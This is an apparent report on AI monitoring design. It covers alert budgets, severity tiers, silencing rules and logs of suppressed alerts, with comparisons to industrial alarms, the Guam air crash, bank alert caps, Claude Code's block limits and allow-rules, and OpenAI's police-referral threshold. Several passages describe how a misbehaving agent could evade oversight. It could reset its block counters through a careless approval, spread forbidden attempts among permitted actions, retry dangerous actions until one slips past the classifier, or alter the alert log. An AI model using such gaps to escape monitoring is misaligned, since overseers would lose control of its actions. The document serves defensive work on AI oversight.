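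| Design | Interventions, normal day | Expected harm prevented, normal day | Expected harm prevented, faulty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| One weighted budget | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| Separate budgets | 20 | 58 | 28 |
| Severe tier exempt, 20 for the rest | 30 | 90 | 90, with 60 interventions |

The weighted budget makes the best use of 20 interventions when the estimates are right. It is also the most fragile, because the faulty detector fills all 20 slots with alerts labelled severe, three-quarters of them worthless. Separate budgets keep the fault from spreading to the other tiers, but they suppress severe alerts even on a normal day and waste slots when a tier has few alerts. Letting severe alerts borrow unused slots from the lower tiers would partly fix this.

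The exempt tier appears to do best on both days, but only because the table is calculated as if a reviewer handles 60 alerts as well as 30. The exemption has no cap, so the burden it puts on the reviewer depends entirely on how many alerts qualify.

At the invented company, the budget of 56 alerts a day suppresses 453 others, 3 of them for harmful sessions. If 5% of the suppressed alerts are marked severe, exempting them from the budget adds about 23 alerts a day, for a total of 79. At five minutes per alert, daily review time rises from 4 hours 40 minutes to 6 hours 35 minutes.

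The extra alerts also make the reviewer less attentive. If the share of true alerts the reviewer acts on falls in a straight line from 90% at 56 alerts to 40% at 509, as assumed before, it is 87.5% at 79. The company then stops 0.15 fewer of the 6 real harms it was already reviewing each day. If the severe alerts are real as often as the other suppressed ones, they include 0.15 real harms a day, of which the reviewer stops 0.13. The exemption therefore barely changes the number of harms stopped, but some of those stopped are now severe instead of ordinary. It is worthwhile if a severe harm is more than about 1.15 times as bad as an ordinary one.

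That test is easy to pass, but a worse problem is that only about one in 150 exempt alerts is real. The reviewer would see one real severe harm a week among some 160 alerts carrying the most serious label. People who learn to distrust that label may act on far fewer than 87.5% of them. A second, more thorough model should therefore check the exempt alerts before a person sees them, provided it misses few enough real harms.

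A small exempt tier, with one weighted budget for everything else, is probably the sensible arrangement for most companies. The Norwegian guidance contains a similar exemption. It discourages a "silent control room" button, which lets operators mute alarms during a crisis, but requires any such button to leave safety-critical alarms sounding.

### Keeping the top tier small

Industrial plants have struggled for decades to keep their highest-priority alarms rare. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, a lightning strike upset the process, and liquid built up in a vessel for hours until it overflowed and exploded. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms were shown as high priority, although many only provided information. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms and missed the information that could have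 prevented it.

The main industry guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial equipment. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that EEMUA recommends making 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, but that the actual split is 25%, 40% and 35%. It lists identical actual figures for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, so they are presumably a rough pooled estimate. Still, Hills found a similar excess in a dissertation on company alarm data, with high-priority alarms averaging five to six times their recommended share.

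One cause of inflated severity labels is the default setting. *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, from the International Society of Automation, describes a plant where a large share of alarms were "critical" only because nobody had chosen another level. Incentives probably inflate labels too, since an engineer may have to answer for labeling a dangerous alert as minor but rarely for labeling a minor one as severe.

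Drift of this size would ruin the invented company's exemption. If 35% of its suppressed alerts were labeled severe, the reviewer would get 159 more alerts a day and need 18 hours to read all 215. Under the same assumption about attention, even a reviewer who worked those hours would stop about 5.1 harms a day, down from 5.4.

exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* explains that the 5% target in the ISA-18.2 standard applies to the alarms operators actually see, and that the split among all the alarms engineers have configured may differ. At the invented company, about 26 of the 79 alerts the reviewer sees, or a third, would be severe. The share is that high because the budget has removed most of the minor alerts, not because the labels are badly inflated. To check for drift, the company should calculate the share of severe alerts before applying any limit, when 5% of its 509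 alerts would be about 25.

The number of severe alerts reaching each reviewer still matters. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical plant targets of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day, with about 5% of them high priority, or roughly 14 a day. The invented company's reviewer would get nearly twice that many severe alerts. The comparison is loose because plant operators also have to run the plant, but it suggests that the company's top tier is already large.

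exida describes a stricter remedy. Some engineers score every alarm and give high priority only to the top 5%. This stops drift, but it also imposes a quota, and a company with an unusually dangerous product could have more severe alerts than the quota allows. A trigger for review seems safer. Emerson's table calls for action when high-priority alarms exceed 15%, which at the invented company would mean 76 severe alerts a day.

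The Norwegian guidance also recommends writing rules for assigning priorities, using no more than four levels, and preventing operators from changing the levels themselves. An AI company could likewise require someone other than a rule's author to approve a severe label, and ask for an example of the irreversible damage the rule is meant to prevent.

### When severity is wrong or small harms add up

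Severity estimates are often guesses, but alerts can keep the same ranking even when the estimates are far off. The deletion alert, which has a 5% chance of harm, outranks the draft alert, which has a 60% chance, as long as the deletion would be more than 12 times as harmful. If it were estimated to be 100 times as harmful, that estimate could be eight times too high without changing the order. A few severity tiers, each ten times as severe as the one below, are therefore usually enough, and reviewers are more likely to agree on tiers than on exact numbers.

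A more common mistake is to treat severity ratings as proportional to harm. To compare real sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. These ratings are useful for sorting cases, but a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 1. If a designer multiplied the ratings by probabilities, a 5% chance of a 10 would score 0.5 and a 60% chance of a 1 would score 0.6, so the trivial alert would rank first.

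Severity also depends on circumstances that the command doesn't reveal. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may leak secrets. Anthropic's classifier checks where code is going before allowing it to be sent, and checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. A monitor that gave each command a fixed severity would overrate most uses and underrate the few serious ones.

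The ranking rule undervalues small harms that share a cause. Suppose a monitor raises one alert for each of 1,000 customers an agent may be overcharging by a small amount, and each alert has a 60% chance of concerning a harm of 1. The expected harm per alert is only 0.6, so the rule passes over all of them in favor of alerts with an expected harm of 5. But if one correction would stop all the overcharging, intervening once would prevent an expected harm of 600.

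Grouping solves this only if the system adds up the harm across the group. If it ranks the group by its worst member, the value stays at 0.6. Evidence that builds up slowly also has to be added up. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message that seems harmless alone can look more worrying as part of a pattern within a conversation or across several. The monitor therefore has to keep a running total for each user, agent and suspected cause that includes the alerts it suppresses.

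### What happens when the budget runs out

A limit needs a rule for alerts that arrive after it has been reached. The system can let the flagged action through, block it, slow the agent down or hand the decision to a person. Many limits let everything through by default, because suppressing an alert leaves the agent free to continue.

Severity helps decide whether to let an action through or block it. At the invented company, blocking the suppressed alerts would cause 150 mistaken blocks for each harm stopped, which was too many when stopping a harm was worth 100 mistaken blocks. If stopping a severe harm is worth 1,000, the company should let the ordinary alerts through and block the severe ones, assuming severe alerts are real about as often as ordinary ones.

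Slowing the agent suits harms that grow with each action. A one-minute pause between outgoing emails limits an agent to 60 an hour, which gives a reviewer time to notice a mistake before it reaches thousands of people. Slowing the agent doesn't prevent a harm that takes a single step, and it also delays harmless work.

Handing a decision to a person makes sense when it depends on something only a person knows, such as whether the user meant to cancel a colleague's job. It also requires someone to be available. If an overnight run hands over a decision at 2 a.m., the work waits until morning. A queue of such cases also overloads a tired reviewer, which is the problem the budget was meant to solve.

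| Possible harm | Response when the budget is spent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Let the action through and record it | Small harms add up |
| Moderate, growing with each action | Slow the agent | Harm continues at a lower rate |
| Severe, and depends on what the user wanted | Hold the action and hand over to a person | Nobody is available, or the person approves by reflex |
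| Severe and irreversible, with no ordinary reason to allow it | Block | Legitimate work stops |

For the most severe tier, an AI company should have the monitor block first and let a human reviewer lift the block afterwards, even when the budget has room. Human Factors 101, written by a former UK safety inspector, says that protection against major hazards must never depend on a person responding to an alarm.

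### Claude Code's three-and-twenty rule

Claude Code's auto mode has a limit on blocked actions, and reaching it makes the system stricter. Each time the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and returns control to the user. Anthropic explains in its account of the design that if the agent is running unattended and cannot ask anyone, the run ends.

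Three forbidden attempts in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on something it shouldn't do. The total of twenty catches an agent that never reaches three in a row because it mixes forbidden attempts with permitted actions.

Mistaken blocks rarely exhaust the total of twenty in a short session. At Anthropic's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, it takes 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty mistaken blocks. An agent running for many hours could reach the total without doing anything wrong, so a fixed total becomes stricter as sessions get longer. A limit on the rate of blocks, such as twenty per thousand actions, would avoid this. Mistaken blocks can reach the limit of three more easily than the 0.4% rate suggests, because an agent that keeps trying to do one legitimate thing may be wrongly blocked for the same reason each time.

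The rule offers less protection against dangerous attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent that tried three different dangerous actions would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, which has a 17% miss rate. Real attempts probably aren't independent, and an agent often chooses something safer after a block, but the rule still mainly limits how long an agent can keep trying.

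Neither count depends on severity. Three blocked attempts to install an unfamiliar package end the agent's autonomy, but a single blocked attempt to wipe a production database does not. A designer could instead weight each block by severity and end the agent's autonomy when the weights add up to three. A severe block would have a weight of three, so one would be enough.

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide, approving a prompted action after the handover resets the counters. One careless approval could therefore give a misbehaving agent its full allowance again, and people often approve dangerous commands.

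Claude Code doesn't use a count to decide whether to block the worst actions. Its more than twenty default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. A user can authorise many of these actions by asking for them clearly. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a "hard deny", a stricter category that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve, even at the user's request. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

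A hard deny applies whether or not the user agreed, so it rules out the classifier's most common mistake, which is to infer agreement the user never gave. The classifier can still fail to recognise a leak, and it missed 5.7% of artificial leaks in Anthropic's earlier test.

Users can also get around a hard deny by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, so it restrains the agent more than the person. By contrast, Anthropic states in its manual that explicit deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks, and that no mode automatically approves certain actions. However, users in the mode that skips permission checks can still turn off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands.

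### When to tell the police

The highest tier for a chatbot's users involves possible violence against other people, and the strongest intervention in that tier is a report to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The account belonged to an 18-year-old. In February 2026 she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

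O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that the company would refer a user to the police only if it identified "credible and imminent planning", which its reviewers had not found in the account. The monitor had therefore detected the user and a person had reviewed the case, but it did not meet the threshold for the strongest intervention, a police referral.

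The letter also describes a looser standard for referring accounts. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help judge difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under these criteria.

OpenAI had begun that change "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention re-examining older cases under the new criteria. A company that lowers its threshold for severe harm should apply the new threshold to closed cases too, because the people in them may still be dangerous.

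After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of its automated thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. The company had not learned about the attacker's second account until her name became public. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder for the company to monitor without reducing the danger.

By April 2026, OpenAI was describing a tiered process in which automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff review it in context and can ban the user. A few cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible.

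Under the ranking rule, the original threshold was open to criticism because requiring evidence of a definite plan sets a minimum for *p* and gives no weight to *s*, although a small chance of several deaths may justify a report. But a lower threshold would also refer more people who would never have hurt anyone. If, to use invented figures, one referred user in 1,000 were going to attack and the police could prevent half of those attacks, it would take 2,000 referrals to prevent one. Any low threshold for a rare crime would similarly require many referrals for each crime prevented, and the formula doesn't determine how many innocent people it is fair to expose to a police investigation.

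OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so the number can't show how far the threshold moved. It also didn't say how many referrals led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing either figure.

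In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, it passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI. Brazilian authorities accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A company that refers more people on less definite evidence has more reason to send the whole conversation.

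OpenAI reports far more often when it doesn't have to predict what someone will do. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its quarterly rate of referrals for violence. Those reports covered almost the same number of pieces of content, which a reviewer or a matching program can examine directly.

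Courts may eventually set a minimum standard. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it should have warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Every claim is untested, and no court has applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, the province can't check whether the conversations fell short of the threshold OpenAI used in 2025.

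## Writing, reviewing and ending silencing rules

A silencing rule suppresses every alert that fits a description, even when the alert has a high score or there are few alerts that day. A budget suppresses alerts only when there are too many, and it still lets the highest-scoring ones through. A silencing rule can completely remove a known source of false alarms, but it also suppresses alerts about any real harm that fits the same description.

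Suppose 200 of the invented company's 509 daily alerts come from a script that deletes temporary files, which the monitor mistakes for customer records. A rule that silences these alerts leaves 309 for the day's 56 interventions. But if the script one day deletes real customer records, the rule would silence that alert too, even if it scored high enough to reach the reviewer under a budget alone.

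Finding no real harm in a sample of past alerts is only limited support for such a rule. If reviewers check 300 of the script's alerts and find no real harm, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are real. At 200 alerts a day, that could still mean up to two harms a day. Checking 6,000 alerts would lower the limit to one harm every ten days, but at five minutes each it would take 500 hours. The company therefore needs to know why the alerts are false, because checking enough of them to justify the rule would take too long.

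### The silenced warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a radar-based system at Guam to warn controllers when aircraft flew too low, but it had silenced the system in almost all of the area it covered.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) traces the silencing to March 1993, when the FAA developed new software to deal with the system's many false alarms. The system had covered a 55-nautical-mile radius around the radar. The new software ignored everything within 54 nautical miles, which left a ring one mile wide, or about 4% of the original area.

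FAA staff reportedly meant the change to last only until they found a better solution, but the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) notes that no document records their agreement. The change took effect in February 1995 and was still in force 30 months later, when flight 801 crashed.

The FAA had several chances to end the inhibition. In July 1995 its evaluators noted it in a report on the Guam facility, but only as an "informational" item, which required no action. The same month, a national review of these warning systems covered Guam. The FAA later reported that it had verified the alignment of the approach zones at every site, but that check doesn't show whether an aircraft inside a zone would set off an alert. In April 1996 a new version of the software came into use with the same setting. The FAA evaluated the facility again in April 1997 and didn't mention the inhibition.

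A similar accident had already happened in 1989, when an airliner struck four cables near Kansas City inside an area where the FAA had inhibited the warning. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA issued guidance. In January 1994, the NTSB closed the matter as resolved and the FAA delivered the modified software to Guam.

After the crash, investigators simulated the system without the inhibition. It raised an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The radar controller would have had to call the control tower, which would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough.

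The warning might still have failed to prevent the crash. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower. A separate system for aircraft en route put a silent alert on his display about six seconds before the crash, but he didn't notice it. The captain also failed to react properly to warnings from the aircraft's own equipment. Dunham's *Summary of FAA MSAW Review*, an NTSB memo on interviews at ten other facilities, reported that repeated nuisance alarms tended to make controllers tune out the horn.

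The NTSB's *Findings* attribute the crash mainly to two failures: the captain lost track of the aircraft's position and descended too early, and the first officer and flight engineer failed to monitor or challenge him properly. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's poor training contributed to those failures. The FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and its failure to manage the system adequately also contributed to the accident. The FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468* restates this verdict but attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" and leaves out the failure of management. That omission matters to anyone who writes silencing rules, because better management could have ended the inhibition before the crash.

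The FAA restored the system 17 days after the accident, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. About 18 false alarms a day remained. The NTSB gives no count from before the inhibition, so it isn't clear how much the adjustments helped. But the FAA evidently had a workable alternative to silencing 96% of the area.

### What a sound rule contains

A silencing rule needs a narrow scope, a stated reason, an owner, an expiry date, a condition that cancels it early, and a check that the rest of the monitor still works. For the invented company's file-deletion script, the rule might look like this:

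| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Alerts about deletions by version 4 of the script, in test storage only, excluding the severe tier |
| Reason | The monitor mistakes temporary files for customer records, and engineers are correcting it |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a second person's approval |
| Expiry | 14 days, with no automatic renewal |
| Cancelling condition | A new version of the script, wider permissions for it, or more than 300 matching alerts in a day |
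| Check | A planted deletion of dummy records in customer storage still causes an intervention |

A silencing rule's scope should cover the false alarms and as little else as possible. In Prometheus' Alertmanager, an engineer defines a silence by the labels an alert must match. The engineer also enters a start time, a duration, their name and a reason, and can preview the matching alerts, according to a Chinese-language handbook by yunlzheng. The preview helps catch a scope that is far too broad, but it includes only current alerts. An AI company should also test a proposed rule on several months of past alerts, including every alert for a confirmed harm. If the rule would have silenced any of those confirmed-harm alerts, its scope should be narrowed.

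In process plants, an operator can temporarily "shelve" a nuisance alarm. Engineers can also build in permanent rules, called designed suppression, that withhold alarms when the state of the plant would make them misleading. Alford (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, lists designed suppression among the techniques for start-ups and for unplanned events such as a compressor trip. Plants can also take an alarm out of service, usually for maintenance. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international counterpart of ISA-18.2, covers these three methods separately and has sections on shift changes, unauthorised suppression and shelving the most closely managed alarms.

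The distinction is useful for AI monitors because the three need different approval. One reviewer could shelve a noisy alert for an hour without anyone else's approval, but a rule that permanently exempts a type of agent deserves the same scrutiny as a change to the monitor. The Guam inhibition began as a temporary measure but stayed in place as if it were permanent, without the review a permanent change should get.

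Software can enforce the time limit. The OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType* is part of a specification for industrial alarm software, and IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026) describes the specification's alarm model as designed in accordance with both standards. It provides two kinds of shelving:

- Timed shelving silences an alarm for a fixed period, however often the alarm starts and stops. An alarm that sounds more than ten times in a minute might get a few minutes of it.
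- One-shot shelving lasts until the alarm condition clears. It suits a low-level alarm on a tank that is out of use, because the shelving ends by itself once the tank is back in operation and the level returns to normal.

A plant can set a maximum time for both. Without a maximum, an alarm under one-shot shelving could stay silent indefinitely if its condition never clears. Under the specification, software that restarts should recover the list of shelved alarms, but it must treat an alarm as active if it can't tell whether that alarm was shelved. At Guam, by contrast, a new software version carried the inhibition forward. An AI company could go further than the specification and require fresh approval of every silencing rule whenever it replaces the monitor, because the new monitor may not make the mistake that justified the rule.

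The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, makes a similar distinction. A paused alarm comes back by itself after a set time, while an alarm that is off stays off until someone restores it. Either state can apply to the sound alone or to the whole alarm, so a nurse can silence the sound and leave the visual signal on. Similarly, a company could stop an alert from paging a reviewer but keep it visible on a dashboard.

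When a silencing rule expires overnight, hundreds of false alarms can reach whoever is on duty, and people who have been through that will choose long expiry dates or renew rules without checking them. The system should warn the rule's owner a few days ahead and make renewal take some effort, such as rewriting the reason for the rule. With monthly expiry, someone would have had to renew the Guam inhibition about 30 times. Some of those renewals would probably have been made without checking, but a single refusal would have ended the inhibition.

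A cancelling condition ends a silencing rule as soon as the reason for the rule no longer holds. Prometheus' inhibition rules work this way, since they mute one set of alerts only while another alert is active. If that other alert falsely reports that a whole group of servers is unreachable, the rule can mute genuine warnings from every server in the group.

Conditions that people apply by hand are less dependable. Dunham describes how controllers at Palm Springs, California, routinely inhibited part of their low-altitude warning on clear days, presumably because pilots could then see the mountains. This is much safer than inhibiting it in all weather, but somebody has to remember to restore the warning when clouds arrive. For an AI agent, software can detect many of the relevant changes, such as new permissions or access to a live database, and automatically cancel the silencing rule.

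Finally, the company should check that the monitor still catches harms outside the rule's scope, because a missing notification could mean either that the rule is working or that the monitor has failed. To test this, the company should plant one case that fits the rule, which should produce a suppressed alert, and another just outside it, which should trigger an intervention. If the monitor doesn't intervene in the second case, the rule's scope is too wide or the monitor has failed.

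### Allow-rules in Claude Code

Users of AI agents also write silencing rules, often without thinking of them as safety decisions. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets every command that matches a pattern run without an approval request. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created such a rule for shell commands, which the agent uses to run programs and change files. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

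Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python code. A user might add that rule to avoid repeatedly approving the same test program, but it also lets the agent run Python code that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. About 48% of active users have a rule that permits almost anything if the base is all active users, or about 24% if it is only those with allow-rules.

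The pattern in such a rule gives its scope but not the reason, expiry date or cancelling condition that a sound rule has, so a rule written for one afternoon's testing can still apply a year later. Some users don't limit the scope either. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

How much protection a silencing rule removes depends on the check it replaces. A user as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment loses fairly little protection by silencing the prompts. A broad rule that let commands skip auto mode's classifier would remove much more, because the classifier is far more reliable than such a user.

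This may explain why auto mode sets aside allow-rules that are broad enough to permit any code. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier sees a command, so users need to keep those accurate. Auto mode doesn't edit the settings file, so the broad rules return as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to run one blocked action therefore brings back all of them. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking users to confirm old rules when they switch, or by letting rules expire.

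Developers can also make narrow rules easier to write. When a user approves the same test program for the fifth time, the agent's software could offer to allow that exact program, in that project, until the end of the day. Most people would probably accept, since it would stop the interruptions that annoy them.

### Finding rules that have outlived their reason

A review needs a complete list of rules, but the rules are often scattered. Engineers create Prometheus silences in a web interface but write inhibition rules in a configuration file. Grafana deliberately has no screen for managing inhibition rules, so an auditor who checks only the screens would miss them. Claude Code's allow-rules are in settings files, which may be on hundreds of employees' computers.

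The people who rely on the monitor may not know what is silenced. In the interviews Dunham reviewed, operational staff generally didn't know where their inhibited areas were, how to find out or who could approve them. A company can test for this by asking a few reviewers to name the silencing rules that affect their work.

Reviews should also be frequent. US pipeline regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, require operators to identify at least once a month any safety-related points that have had alarms inhibited. An AI company might start with the same interval, since its models and tools often change within weeks. Several signs suggest that a rule needs attention:

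| Sign | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts have matched for a month | The fault is gone, or the monitor has stopped checking | Plant a matching case, then delete the rule if the monitor detects it |
| Far more alerts match than at first | The rule now covers something new | Suspend it and examine the new alerts |
| The owner has left, or nobody can explain the reason | The rule survives by default | Let it expire unless someone takes responsibility for it |
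| The agent has new tools or permissions | The old evidence no longer applies | Test the rule again on recent alerts |
| The owner has renewed it several times | A temporary fix has become permanent | Correct the monitor or narrow the rule |

The easiest decision in the review is to delete a silencing rule that has matched no alerts. Such a rule saves no interruptions, and it could silence the alert for the next real harm that fits it.

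If a rule still matches alerts, the company can suspend it briefly and see whether the false alarms return. If the invented company's 200 silenced alerts arrive evenly through the day, a two-hour suspension would send the reviewer about 17 more, or nearly an hour and a half of work. Seventeen alerts are enough to show whether engineers have fixed the original fault, but far too few to rule out rare harms. A record of suppressed alerts would let the company run the same check without interrupting anyone.

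Inspecting the settings can miss rules that nobody knows about. After the Guam crash, the FAA recertified its warning system at all 193 sites and also used aircraft to test it at 23 of them. One of these flights revealed a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, according to the NTSB chronology. An AI company can similarly plant harmless test cases for every kind of harm its monitor should detect, including kinds that no listed rule affects. If a test case of one of those unaffected kinds causes no intervention, the company should look for a forgotten rule as well as a fault in the monitor.

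## Logging suppressed alerts and estimating the harms among them

Unless the monitor logs a suppressed alert, nobody can find out about it later. Storage is cheap, but the log collects some of the most sensitive things that users and agents do. If one of the alerts turns out to be real, the company will also have to explain why nobody read it.

### What a company can learn from a log

Without a log, the invented company learns about the 3 harmful sessions whose alerts it suppresses each day only if a customer complains. It therefore can't tell whether its budget of 56 is too small or whether a silencing rule has begun to hide something new.

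U.S. Bank measured what it missed by limiting its alerts, then stopped measuring. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and their software raises alerts for investigators to check. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes how the bank put fixed caps on its six largest sources of alerts, which let it manage with about 30 investigators. The bank also used a cooldown, so once an account had raised an alert, the same checks couldn't raise another for 90 days, however suspicious the account became.

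From 2007 the bank's staff sampled alerts from just below the caps and investigated them. In November 2011 they concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a report to the authorities. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps for about two more years. A later review of three checks found that the cooldown had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating, and a wider review led the bank to file 1,528 late reports.

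Few AI monitors will have so many real cases there. At the invented company, about 1% of alerts just below the cut-off are real, so the harm would be much harder to notice without a deliberate search.

A log also helps investigators reconstruct an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends describing the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm. It warns that some evidence, such as text an attacker inserted into the agent's context, may be gone by the time anyone investigates. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need the model's complete inputs and can use records from other components, such as filters, to help explain the cause. If the record of a suppressed alert is missing, investigators may conclude that the monitor failed to detect the harm, and the company may replace the monitor while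 keeping the limit that suppressed its alert.

A log also preserves patterns among minor alerts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A cooldown would suppress most of the resulting alerts as repeats.

### Objections to keeping one

Nearly all suppressed alerts are false, so the log mostly records people who did nothing wrong. Replacing their names with codes protects them only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from similarly treated data.

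The log is also a target for theft, because it may contain passwords and customer records that the agent handled, and a thief could learn from it which behaviour the monitor detects but lets through. An agent with access to the log could alter it, so the company should store it where neither the agent nor the reviewers can edit it.

Lawyers may worry that the log proves the company's own system raised a warning. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting show how a plaintiff might use such a record. In a suit that Fortune (2026) covered in March, the parents of a wounded girl alleged that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning a mass killing. Later complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions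 to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). People at OpenAI had read those conversations, so the cases don't settle a company's liability when nobody opened the warning.

Under the banking rules FinCEN applied to U.S. Bank, reckless disregard or wilful blindness was enough for a violation, and FinCEN counted the end of the testing against the bank. It also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Most AI companies have no comparable duty to monitor and report, but a company that samples its log and acts on the results is probably in a better position than one that never looks at its log.

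The last objection is that the log could become a second queue. Reading all 453 alerts suppressed each day would take nearly 38 hours, and if managers insisted on this, the limit would achieve nothing. Sampling avoids this, but the company should say in writing that it samples the log and doesn't promise to review every entry.

### Keeping less information

Most of these objections are to storing the prompts, files and outputs behind an alert. A company can store less of this content, or delete it sooner, and still learn a good deal.

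| What the company keeps | What it can find out | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Daily counts for each limit | Whether a rule has started to match far more alerts | Any idea of which alerts were real |
| Scores and rules, without content | How many alerts a different limit would have suppressed | A way to check the alerts, unless someone else has the content |
| Full content for a short time | Whether a sample of alerts was real | Evidence about incidents that come to light later |
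| A second model's verdict on each alert, without content | Roughly how many were real | A way to check the second model |

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers who use its most capable models, the Mythos class, to let it store their content for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. The requirement applies even to business customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer doesn't keep their content after processing a request. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored content. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged cases, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

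Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A company that copies this rule has to decide whether a suppressed alert counts as a flag. If it does, the invented company would keep the content behind all 13,590 alerts suppressed in a month, nearly all of which are false.

Scores can outlast content. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

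OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a way to find patterns across requests without OpenAI seeing the content. Automated systems compare a customer's related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of any alert. The content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. This protects privacy well, but OpenAI can't check whether an alert was real unless the customer shares the evidence.

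For most companies, a sensible compromise is to keep content for about a month, review a sample within that time, and keep the scores and rules for longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

### What each record should contain

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Times of the alert and of the flagged action | Check whether an intervention could have come early enough |
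| Session, agent and user, under coded names | Find patterns among minor alerts |
| Score, threshold and version of the monitor | Compare alerts and test other thresholds |
| Suspected harm and severity tier | Examine the worst cases first |
| Every limit that would have suppressed the alert | Attribute a missed harm to the right limit |
| Budget left and cooldown time remaining | See whether a slightly looser limit would have let the alert through |
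| What the agent did next | Establish whether any harm followed |
| Where the content is, and when it will be deleted | Retrieve the evidence in time |
| Chance of selection for review, and the verdict | Turn a sample into an estimate |

The record of a suppressed alert should name every limit that applied, because two often overlap. If a cooldown and an exhausted budget both blocked an alert, raising the budget or shortening the cooldown alone would not have let it through. The monitor should also record its own failures. Without that record, a session it couldn't score because of a timeout looks the same as one it judged safe.

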